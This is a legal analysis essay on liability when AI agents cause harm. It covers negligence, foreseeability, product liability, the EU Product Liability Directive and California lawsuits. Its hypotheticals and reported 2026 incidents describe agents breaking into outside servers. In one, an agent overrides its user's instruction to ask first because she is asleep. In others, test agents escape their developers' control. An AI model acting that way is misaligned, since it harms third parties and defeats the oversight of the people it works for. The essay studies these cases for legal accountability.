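In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that whether the owner should have kept somebody on board depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of the precaution (B). The owner was careless if B was less than P multiplied by L. Because the harbour was crowded and busy, Hand decided that someone should have been aboard during working hours.

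For the hotel, L is $150,000. Nobody knows P, but if an agent like this one breaks into an outsider's computer once in every 500 years of use, the expected loss is $300 a year.

As a precaution, the software could require the agent to get a staff member's approval before it enters any system not on the hotel's list. If the agent asks twice a week, each request takes three minutes and staff time costs $30 an hour, this costs $156 a year. Tired staff will sometimes approve requests they should refuse. But even if the precaution prevents only four intrusions in five, it avoids $240 of expected loss, so a reasonable hotel would take it.

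Approving every action would cost about $12,000 a year, at 200 actions a day and 20 seconds each. Hand's formula would require it only if the yearly chance of an intrusion were at least about one in twelve.

The result depends on the assumed value of P. At one chance in 2,000, the cheaper step avoids only $60 of expected damage a year and no longer justifies its $156 cost. The vendor can estimate P better than a hotel can. A hotel may never see an intrusion, but a vendor with 10,000 such customers would see about 20 a year at the first rate, causing $3 million of damage. If the vendor spent $200,000 a year to make the approval step standard, and its customers spent $1.56 million of staff time using it, the total would still be well below the $2.4 million of damage avoided. A vendor that had seen reports of those intrusions and left the step out would be hard to defend.

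American juries seldom hear the formula, since judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonable person would do. English judges weigh the same factors without multiplying them. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside a ground. Balls had left the ground only about six times in some 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been careless. But in the second *Wagon Mound* case (1967), about a ship that leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, the Privy Council explained that a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk if removing it takes no effort or money. Taking away access that an agent does not need takes almost none of either. A hotel whose purchasing agent could also reach the building's network controls would therefore struggle to justify that access, whatever P was.

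Evidence that a defendant took as much care as its competitors is relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm they would have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### The kind of harm and the way it happens

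Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open one evening under a canvas tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and a lamp fell down the hole. The vapour exploded, and the younger boy, who was eight, was severely burned. The explosion was a freak event, but anybody could have predicted that a child might burn himself on a lamp. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability. The kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens need not be.

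Members of the IMDA group thought the rule deals with much of the problem of unpredictable agents. In their example, a company uses an agent to trade and the agent steals from other people's accounts. The company may not have expected theft, but it could have expected a trading agent to lose people money, and theft was just the way the loss happened.

It is difficult to decide how broadly to describe the harm. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a worker let an asbestos cement lid slide into a bath of extremely hot liquid. A minute or two later the lid reacted chemically and the liquid erupted over another man. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable because a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not, although a splash would also have burned him. It is hard to see much difference between that case and *Hughes*.

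A sensible judge might describe the harm as damage to other people's computer systems, which is a foreseeable result of giving software a browser and letting it keep trying until it succeeds. If the stranger's lawyer describes it as "financial loss", the test seems too easy to meet, because almost any agent with a payment card could foreseeably cause that. The hotel's lawyer would call it "an attack on an unrelated company's server by software that buys lamps", which is so narrow that it again requires the manner of the harm to be foreseeable.

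Whether a deployer was careless also depends on what was known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients became paralysed after a hospital gave them contaminated anaesthetic. The hospital had kept the glass containers in disinfectant, which seeped in through invisible cracks. The Court of Appeal judged the hospital by what doctors knew at the time of the operations in 1947, when nobody had noticed that risk. A hotel that bought its agent in 2024 could similarly argue that nobody had noticed the risk of break-ins, but that argument would not be believable for conduct after the incidents of summer 2026.

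### Known unpredictability

People who build or use AI agents know that agents sometimes behave unexpectedly. Some members of the IMDA group concluded that companies therefore foresee unexpected behaviour in general and accept the risk of it. On this argument, the more freedom a company gives an agent, the harder it is for the company to claim that it couldn't have foreseen what the agent did.

Negligence requires that the defendant could have foreseen the particular kind of harm that occurred. Foreseeing that something may go wrong is not enough, because that is true of every activity. As agents take on more general work, they may cause kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, and the people harmed would then have no negligence claim. The IMDA group regarded what to do in such cases as a question for policymakers.

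Some precautions work even when nobody has predicted the harm, and the reply gives them too little weight, although it is right about remoteness. A spending limit stops an extravagant order whether the cause is a misread instruction, a malicious web page or something no engineer has imagined. Narrow permissions, a list of approved sites, alerts and a reliable off switch also work against unforeseen causes. A company that knows it cannot predict what its agent will do has more reason to use such precautions, and a court can find it careless for leaving them out. The claimant must still have suffered a foreseeable kind of harm, but most harm done by agents so far has been of familiar kinds, such as lost data, wasted money and damaged computers.

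California's AB 316 bars the defence that an AI acted alone, but it fits a negligence approach because defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

The UK taskforce also based its answer on foreseeability. An independent decision by another person often breaks the chain of causation, ending the original wrongdoer's responsibility. If an agent's autonomous act, which looks rather like such a decision, also broke the chain, there might be nobody left to hold responsible. Freshfields quotes the taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much depends on what the system can do, how much autonomy it has and how closely people supervised it or should have.

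The taskforce considered careless users and developers of narrow applications more likely to be liable than makers of general-purpose models, at least where someone puts a general model to a use that its maker could not foresee or that nobody tested properly. The hotel's vendor sells a purchasing agent, so it should have tested what the agent does when a supplier's website refuses an order. The model's developer may not have foreseen that anyone would use it to buy hotel lamps.

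That distinction is persuasive for mistakes that depend on the job, such as ordering the wrong quantity. It is less persuasive for a tendency to break into computers when blocked, because the developer may have unintentionally trained that tendency into the model, and it could appear in any job. The IMDA group disagreed on a similar point. Some members would expect model developers only to test for and guard against general risks, since nobody can anticipate every use. Others replied that developers have the most control over the model's basic behaviour. Under either view, breaking the law to finish a task seems general enough for a developer to test for.

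### When a person misuses the AI

Human misuse usually breaks the chain of causation. The taskforce compared an AI company to a knife maker, which knows that some customers will stab people but is not generally liable when one does. An AI developer or deployer could still be liable if the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if it could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for it to be liable.

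OpenAI is relying on similar reasoning in Florida, where a woman has sued it over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general has separately sued the company, with claims that include negligence and gross negligence, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

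The knife comparison does not help a company whose agent broke into a server on its own. Nobody picked up the knife.

### Alice and the midnight class

The IMDA group tested the law on a hypothetical user, Alice. Company Y sells her an AI personal assistant that can operate a computer. Y's terms forbid illegal uses, warn that the agent may take unexpected actions, and make Alice responsible for all of them. Alice keeps her contact and card details in a document stored with a cloud company, Z. Whenever she gives the agent a task, she tells it to ask before doing anything sensitive or with serious consequences.

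Alice tells her agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. Z is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document and hacks into Z's servers to get it. The hack keeps Z down for more hours and makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers suffer identity theft. The agent writes in its reasoning that it ought to consult Alice, but that she is asleep and the class may fill up.

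The group went through what each participant could have done:

- The model developer could have trained the model to follow instructions, built in guardrails against illegal acts, and told its customers where those guardrails were weak.
- Company Y could have tested how readily the agent took illegal steps, added safeguards if the results were poor, and given users a way to supervise it.
- The supplier of the browser tool had a product that worked as intended, though it might have blocked websites known to be harmful.
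- Alice could have watched the agent constantly, but then she might as well have booked the class herself. Members suggested judging her as a reasonable non-technical user.

They thought the break-in could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care. They also thought a court might find it too remote for liability, because hacking a cloud company is a large escalation from running errands.

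On the facts given, Company Y seems to be treated too leniently. Alice's safeguard was a sentence in her instructions, which the model could disregard, and did. Y could have built the software so that the browser could not take certain steps without her approval. If Y knew that agents sometimes override instructions, the Hand formula would probably require such a control, since Y could build it once for all its customers. Y's disclaimer is no defense to Z's claim, because Z never agreed to it.

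A court could also reduce Z's damages if Z's own security was careless. The group assumed that Z's security met the industry standard, but asked whether companies whose systems agents use should also guard against agents specifically. If the hotel's stranger were found 20% to blame, his damages would fall from $150,000 to $120,000. In a few American states, including Virginia and Maryland, he would recover nothing.

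### The break-ins of 2026

Real agents did much the same to outsiders in 2026, several during their developers' own tests. In July, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it. In a letter to OpenAI on behalf of 15 states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) disputed that the company's test environment had been isolated.

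Anthropic disclosed four incidents between late July and early September in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

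In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

In these cases the developer was also the deployer, so a claimant would not have to choose between companies. Foreseeability looks easiest to show in Anthropic's incidents, because a company that sets an agent to attack a pretend target can easily predict what will happen if the target is real. The dispute would be over whether a careful company would have caught the faulty connection. In OpenAI's case, a claimant would also ask why nobody noticed for days. Late discovery can be a separate breach, which makes the company liable for any damage that a prompt alarm would have prevented.

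But negligence law helps only people who can prove a loss. Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach completely unacceptable but its direct effects minor. A government that could prove only minor damage would recover little. US state authorities have therefore turned to other laws.

### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Much of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* would suit a negligence claim, although it does not rest on negligence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, so that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". He says the company deliberately left out or removed the safeguards it puts into its public models during experiments.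 He also alleges that it broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that agents had already got out.

OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number supports his claim that the attack was not an isolated accident, but nobody can use it to calculate the probability of harm (P) in Hand's formula without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, adds that the company has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employee records.

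The first legal basis is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as safe roads or clean air. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court applied public nuisance law to three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Other courts are wary of extending the law this way. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to the sale of opioid painkillers because it considered the law unsuited to lawful products. Bonta has a good answer to that objection because his complaint concerns OpenAI's own experiments, which are more like a factory's pollution than the sale of a product. He must still show a continuing danger and not just a past attack, so the other incidents are very important to his case.

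The second basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI misled users and the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight of its tests. He does not have to prove that anyone lost money. He wants an injunction (a court order to change the company's practices), and he wants OpenAI to give up profits and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation.

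How courts count violations could matter more than the penalty for each one. Eighty losses of control would cost OpenAI $200,000, a trivial sum for such a company. But in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), California's highest court counted one violation for each person who heard a misleading sales pitch. A million misled users would bring the maximum penalty to $2.5 billion. Hugging Face would receive none of it, because civil penalties go to public authorities.

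OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. The comparison with other labs would carry limited weight in a negligence case, for the reason Judge Hand gave about tugs without radios. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

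Four days before Bonta sued, a group of non-profits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same statute and asks only for court orders. Private claimants under that law must have lost money or property themselves, but California's highest court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to deal with the practice it is challenging. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

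### Why the hacking laws fit badly

Laws against hacking offer little help to an outsider whose server an agent has entered by accident, because lawmakers wrote them for deliberate break-ins. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, like the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. The person must have meant to gain access and known that they had no permission.

Alice meant to book a class, Company Y meant to sell an assistant, and the engineers at OpenAI meant to run a test. Perhaps no person or company had the required intention, and the only thing resembling it was the software's written reasoning about how to get in.

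A claimant could try to argue that a company intended the harm its agent caused, because in American tort law a person also intends a result that he knows is substantially certain to follow. A company that runs a million tests may be sure that some agent will break into something. The Restatement (Third) anticipates this argument and would limit the rule to harm to a particular victim or a small group in one place, because otherwise every large manufacturer would be treated as intending the accidents that its statistics predict.

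The case for liability is stronger if a company learns that its agent is inside someone else's system and lets it carry on, because the access from then on looks deliberate. A company that discovers a break-in should therefore stop the agent before doing anything else.

### When the website forbids agents and the user allows them

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity raises the opposite problem, because everyone involved knew what the assistant was doing. Before Perplexity released its browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not allowed in the store. The assistant accessed the store anyway, for customers who had Amazon accounts and asked it to buy things.

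In March 2026 a federal judge in California sided with Amazon, reasoning that if a website bans AI agents from user accounts, an agent's continued access may be illegal even when the user has agreed to it (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit set her order aside on 4 August without deciding whose permission counts. The assistant sends pictures of the user's browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The user, not Perplexity, therefore accessed the site, so Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, did not need to decide whether Perplexity was authorised.

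Judge Smith also worried that if Perplexity were a trespasser, the shoppers who used its assistant might be criminals for helping it. The Act is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. The court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The injunction is therefore gone, but the lawsuit has returned to the lower court.

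An older decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), still favours websites. The Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook with its users' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges in Amazon's case distinguished that decision without overruling it. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) therefore advises AI companies that product design matters. If an agent runs on its developer's servers and contacts a shop directly, its access may count as the developer's own, and the shop's refusal could then be decisive. The agents in the OpenAI tests presumably worked more like that than like Perplexity's assistant, but the lack of intention would still be a problem for anyone suing under the Act.

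The law firm also lists claims that the ruling did not affect, including breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interference with other people's belongings). A contract claim has already worked for LinkedIn. LinkedIn failed to stop hiQ from collecting its public data by using the hacking statute, but a judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and in 2022 hiQ consented to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. Amazon might not be able to do the same to Perplexity, because the shoppers were the ones who agreed to Amazon's terms. Amazon would have to sue its own customers or show that Perplexity had also accepted the terms.

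## Liability without carelessness

Suppose the stranger's negligence claim fails because the hotel had limited what its agent could reach, the vendor had tested whether the agent would break into computers, and the model developer had trained the model not to break the law. The agent got into his server anyway. To recover any of the $150,000 he spent on repairs, he needs a rule of strict liability, which makes somebody pay without proof of carelessness.

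English law has few rules that impose liability without carelessness. Whoever suffers a loss usually bears it unless somebody was negligent or promised a particular result, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm's summary of the taskforce's draft. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce recognised a limited exception for defective products, typically where the AI is part of a physical object. Other rules make one party liable for somebody else's wrong, and the best known applies to employers.

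### Employers, employees and software

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the path of a rival's bus and damaged it. His employer had forbidden its drivers to race or obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because he was doing the job it employed him to do, even though he did it badly.

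If a human assistant had broken into the stranger's server to finish an order for lamps, the hotel might well have to pay, even if its staff rules forbade hacking. The UK taskforce concluded that this rule, called vicarious liability, cannot apply to an AI system's own acts. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and software cannot commit a tort.

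The tool view does not fill this gap. Under that view, the hotel is bound to a contract because a buyer is liable on its own order regardless of fault. Negligence requires an act that is both the defendant's own and careless. If a driver's brakes fail without warning after proper servicing and he hits another car, he has hit it with his own vehicle, but he was not negligent.

A hotel that replaces its purchasing assistant with an agent therefore gets rid of a liability, which leaves anyone the agent harms worse off. Anat Lior, a law professor, argues in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) that the employer's rule should apply by analogy to the people and companies behind AI systems. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), by an expert group advising the European Commission, similarly concludes that a business that uses autonomous technology in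 place of human helpers should be liable for it as it would be for them.

Courts would then have to decide when software has done something wrong. The expert group would have them compare it with a human helper until the technology outperforms people, and after that with comparable technology on the market. The comparison is easy when an agent breaks into somebody else's computer, because a person who knowingly enters one without permission commits a wrong. It is much harder when a medical agent misses fewer tumours than doctors do but misses different ones.

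Treating AI agents like employees could also make businesses liable for more than they are now. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an employee had posted the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. An AI agent has no personal affairs separate from its work, so almost everything it does would count as its deployer's business.

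My main doubt about the proposal is that it would leave most of the loss with the hotel, the company that knew least about the software. The hotel would owe the stranger $150,000 for behaviour that came from the vendor's design or the developer's training. Under terms like Anthropic's, it could recover only $24,000 from the vendor and would have to bear the remaining $126,000 itself.

The existing rule helps when a person was at fault. Whittaker explains that an employer can be vicariously liable if an employee acts wrongfully while using AI. If a careless technician gave the agent an administrator's password, the stranger could sue the hotel even though its managers had acted properly.

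### Duties that a company cannot delegate

A few duties remain with whoever owes them, even if someone else does the work. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by outside contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the council could be liable for the contractors' negligence, because it owed its pupils a duty that it could not delegate.

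The UK taskforce added a discussion of these duties to its final statement. In its example, an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. According to Shoosmiths, the trust could claim a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, unless their contract prevents or limits it.

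Employers similarly owe their workers a safe system of work. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce thinks a party with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm it had to protect against, even if it was not careless in allowing the use of AI.

That conclusion may go further than *Woodland*, which requires negligence by the contractor. If nobody built the diagnostic tool carelessly, a court that still held the trust liable would in effect be treating the tool's wrong diagnosis like a careless doctor's. The taskforce rejected that analogy between an AI tool and an employee for vicarious liability.

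Few claimants can use this route. Under *Woodland*, the victim must be vulnerable or dependent, must already be in the defendant's care, and must have no control over how the defendant does its job. Patients, pupils, prisoners and residents of care homes can qualify. The stranger cannot qualify because he had never dealt with the hotel.

### Is software a product?

A manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by its defective products, even if it was not careless. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 calls a product defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The Act covers death, personal injury, and damage to private property above £275.

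The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, and the UK taskforce thinks that a purely software system is unlikely to count as goods. Whether the Act applies therefore depends on what the software is attached to. If a hotel's AI agent steers a delivery robot into a guest, she can sue the robot's manufacturer under the Act. If the same agent, running in a data centre, orders a peanut dessert for a guest who has told it about her allergy, she has to prove negligence.

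The Law Commission is reviewing product liability, including the status of pure software. Covering software would help the second guest but might not help the stranger, because the Act excludes damage to business property.

American product liability is mostly state law. The usual starting point is the Restatement (Third) of Torts on products liability, which defines a product as tangible property but lets courts include other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. Judges have often separated what a thing does from the information it contains:

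- In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it failed to do what its designers intended.
- In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that an algorithm New Jersey judges used when deciding whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under that state's law.
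- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

This distinction seems to favour the stranger, because he is complaining about what the agent did to his server. A chatbot's bad advice is closer to the information in the mushroom book.

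American product liability is often less strict than its name suggests, because in many states a claimant who alleges a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost. In the hotel case, the claimant would have to argue again about the agent's approval steps and permissions, with much the same evidence that failed to prove negligence.

Liability for a manufacturing defect is stricter, because the claimant need only show that the item departed from its intended design, as a car with a cracked axle typically does. The stranger could argue that no vendor designs a purchasing agent to break into servers, so this one also departed from its design. The vendor would reply that every customer runs the same software, so there is no faulty unit to compare with the good ones. The stranger's argument has some force, but it would make nearly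 every surprising act by an agent a manufacturing defect, and judges may hesitate to accept that.

Congress could settle whether AI counts as a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles whether software is a product for its member states by listing it as one. Its preamble confirms that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

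The new rules cover products that reach the market, or first come into use, from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 added products launched on 9 December itself, which neither the old rules nor the original text of the new ones had covered. A substantial modification or update can also bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Vendors often change the models inside their agents, so agents launched before that date could soon be covered too.

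Only human beings can claim, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over that person's claim. The hotel company therefore has no claim over its booking database, and a business whose server an agent entered would have none either.

The main defendant is the manufacturer, which includes any company that sells the product under its own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to firms that sell AI agents under their own brand. The model developer can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU.

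A deployer that only uses an agent it bought is not on the list. The hotel would become a manufacturer if it built its own agent, or if it substantially modified the vendor's and then put it into service. The Directive puts the loss on the companies that made the software, whereas the employee analogy would put it on the hotel.

**Which losses count.** The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. A victim who suffers any of these can also claim all the financial losses that follow from it. Neither pure economic loss nor a breach of privacy is enough by itself. A consumer whose agent orders 100 mugs gets nothing under the Directive, and neither do people whose private documents an agent merely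 exposes.

Suppose the stranger is a freelance designer in Germany who keeps his server at home, and the vendor launched the agent after the new rules took effect. His $150,000 might divide like this:

| Loss | Amount | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruined server, used for family and work | $5,000 | Yes, because he did not use it only for work |
| Family photographs and household files | $2,000 | Yes |
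| Clients' designs | $143,000 | No, because he used this data for work |

He could argue that the loss of the designs is also covered, because it resulted from covered damage to the server. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would leave the exclusion for professional data with very little effect.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers the product's presentation, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and how it interacts with other products. The vendor may argue that everyone now knows agents misbehave, so nobody is entitled to expect better. I doubt this would succeed if an agent broke into a stranger's computer, because the stranger could surely reasonably expect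 someone else's software to stay out.

Several rules make proof easier. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make his case plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose what it has, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court must presume a defect in any of these cases:

- The defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
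- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that kind of defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The designer could ask the vendor for its test results on break-ins and the agent's record of that night. If the vendor refused, the court would presume a defect. If it complied, he could still seek the same presumption by arguing that software that enters a server to buy lamps has obviously malfunctioned. The vendor could rebut either presumption.

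A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This resembles the foreseeability argument in negligence, but the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what a reasonable company would have noticed. While the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance through updates, it has to keep up with new knowledge. Countries may keep existing laws that deny this defence, and may deny it for particular kinds of product. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose after launch if the cause was its own update or the lack of a necessary safety update.

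An outsider's interference does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. If a malicious web page exploited the defect by tricking the agent, the designer can still recover in full from the vendor, but his own carelessness can reduce his award.

No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. A consumer whose agent destroys her family photographs can therefore ignore a $100 cap in the vendor's terms. The ban protects only the injured person, so a vendor that has paid the designer $7,000 could still try to recover it from the hotel under an indemnity in its contract with the hotel.

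### Late national laws and an abandoned directive

An EU directive has to become national law before one private party can rely on it against another. Member states have until 9 December 2026, and many are running late. By the summer, Croatia and Lithuania had passed their laws and twelve other states had prepared drafts, according to a survey in Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Baird (2026) lists seven more, including France, Ireland and Austria, that had not yet published a draft. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

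A designer in Vienna might therefore have to rely on the old Austrian law for a while. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows, and he might be able to claim compensation from Austria for its delay. The new national laws should be very similar, because states may not give more or less protection than the Directive unless it lets them. Jones Day still expects courts to differ in how they interpret the Directive.

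In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business in the EU whose server an agent enters therefore has to rely on national negligence law, without the help proving its case that the designer gets.

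### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316 removes a defense but does not impose strict liability. It added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, under which "it shall not be a defense" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section defines AI as a machine-based system that works with varying autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, a definition that easily includes agents.

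Under the section, a defendant can still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and can argue that someone else was partly at fault. If the stranger sued the hotel in California, the hotel could not deny responsibility by arguing that the agent decided on the break-in by itself. It could still argue that a reasonable hotel would not have foreseen a break-in, that the vendor had left out an approval step, or that the stranger had used a weak password.

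A defendant may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, although this relies on much the same facts as the forbidden argument that the agent did it by itself. The section probably matters most when a defendant claims that the software's decision broke the chain of causation. It bars that argument, but the claimant must still prove everything else, including carelessness, so it does not help the stranger who could not prove carelessness.

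As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a decision applying the section. It took effect only in January, and California courts presume that new statutes do not apply to earlier events. Hugging Face would be in a good position to use the section if it sued OpenAI in California over the July attack. OpenAI could not argue in its defense that its agents had acted autonomously, but it could ask a jury to consider whether Hugging Face's security was adequate.

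### Escapes of dangerous things

Some lawyers see *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) as a precedent for AI agents. A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable even though he had not been careless. The court's rule was that a person who brings something onto his land that is likely to do harm if it escapes must pay for the damage when it does.

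Some members of the IMDA group found the escape a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour, while others hesitated to call agents dangerous things. Later English cases have narrowed the *Rylands* rule. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery polluted a borehole, and the House of Lords rejected the claim because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage. If an agent causes a wholly new kind of harm, a claimant relying on *Rylands* therefore faces the same problem as one suing in negligence. *Transco v Stockport* (2003) confined the rule to extraordinary uses of land and to people with an interest in the land affected. Running office software is hardly an extraordinary use of land, and renting space on a server gives no interest in land.

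American law has a broader rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and must not be in common use. A hotel's purchasing agent fails the second condition, and probably the first. A developer's experiment with hundreds of agents trained to attack computers is more likely to meet both, at least if damage to other people's machines counts as physical harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous.

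### The case for a new rule, and against it

The IMDA group also considered a strict liability law designed for agents. In one version, the model developer, the company that built the agent and the deployer would share liability. A victim could claim from any of them, and they would then dispute their shares among themselves. Since those disputes could take years, another version would name one company to pay the victim first. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 does something similar for self-driving cars. The insurer pays the victim and can then claim from whoever was responsible for the accident.

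Supporters in the group thought a strict rule would spare victims from having to trace a fault through training, design and deployment. They also thought it would encourage companies to limit what their agents can do and build better safeguards. Opponents worried that users would become careless if somebody else always paid, and that the rule would treat companies with good safeguards the same as companies with none. Supporters replied that even a careful company had released its agent knowing it was unpredictable.

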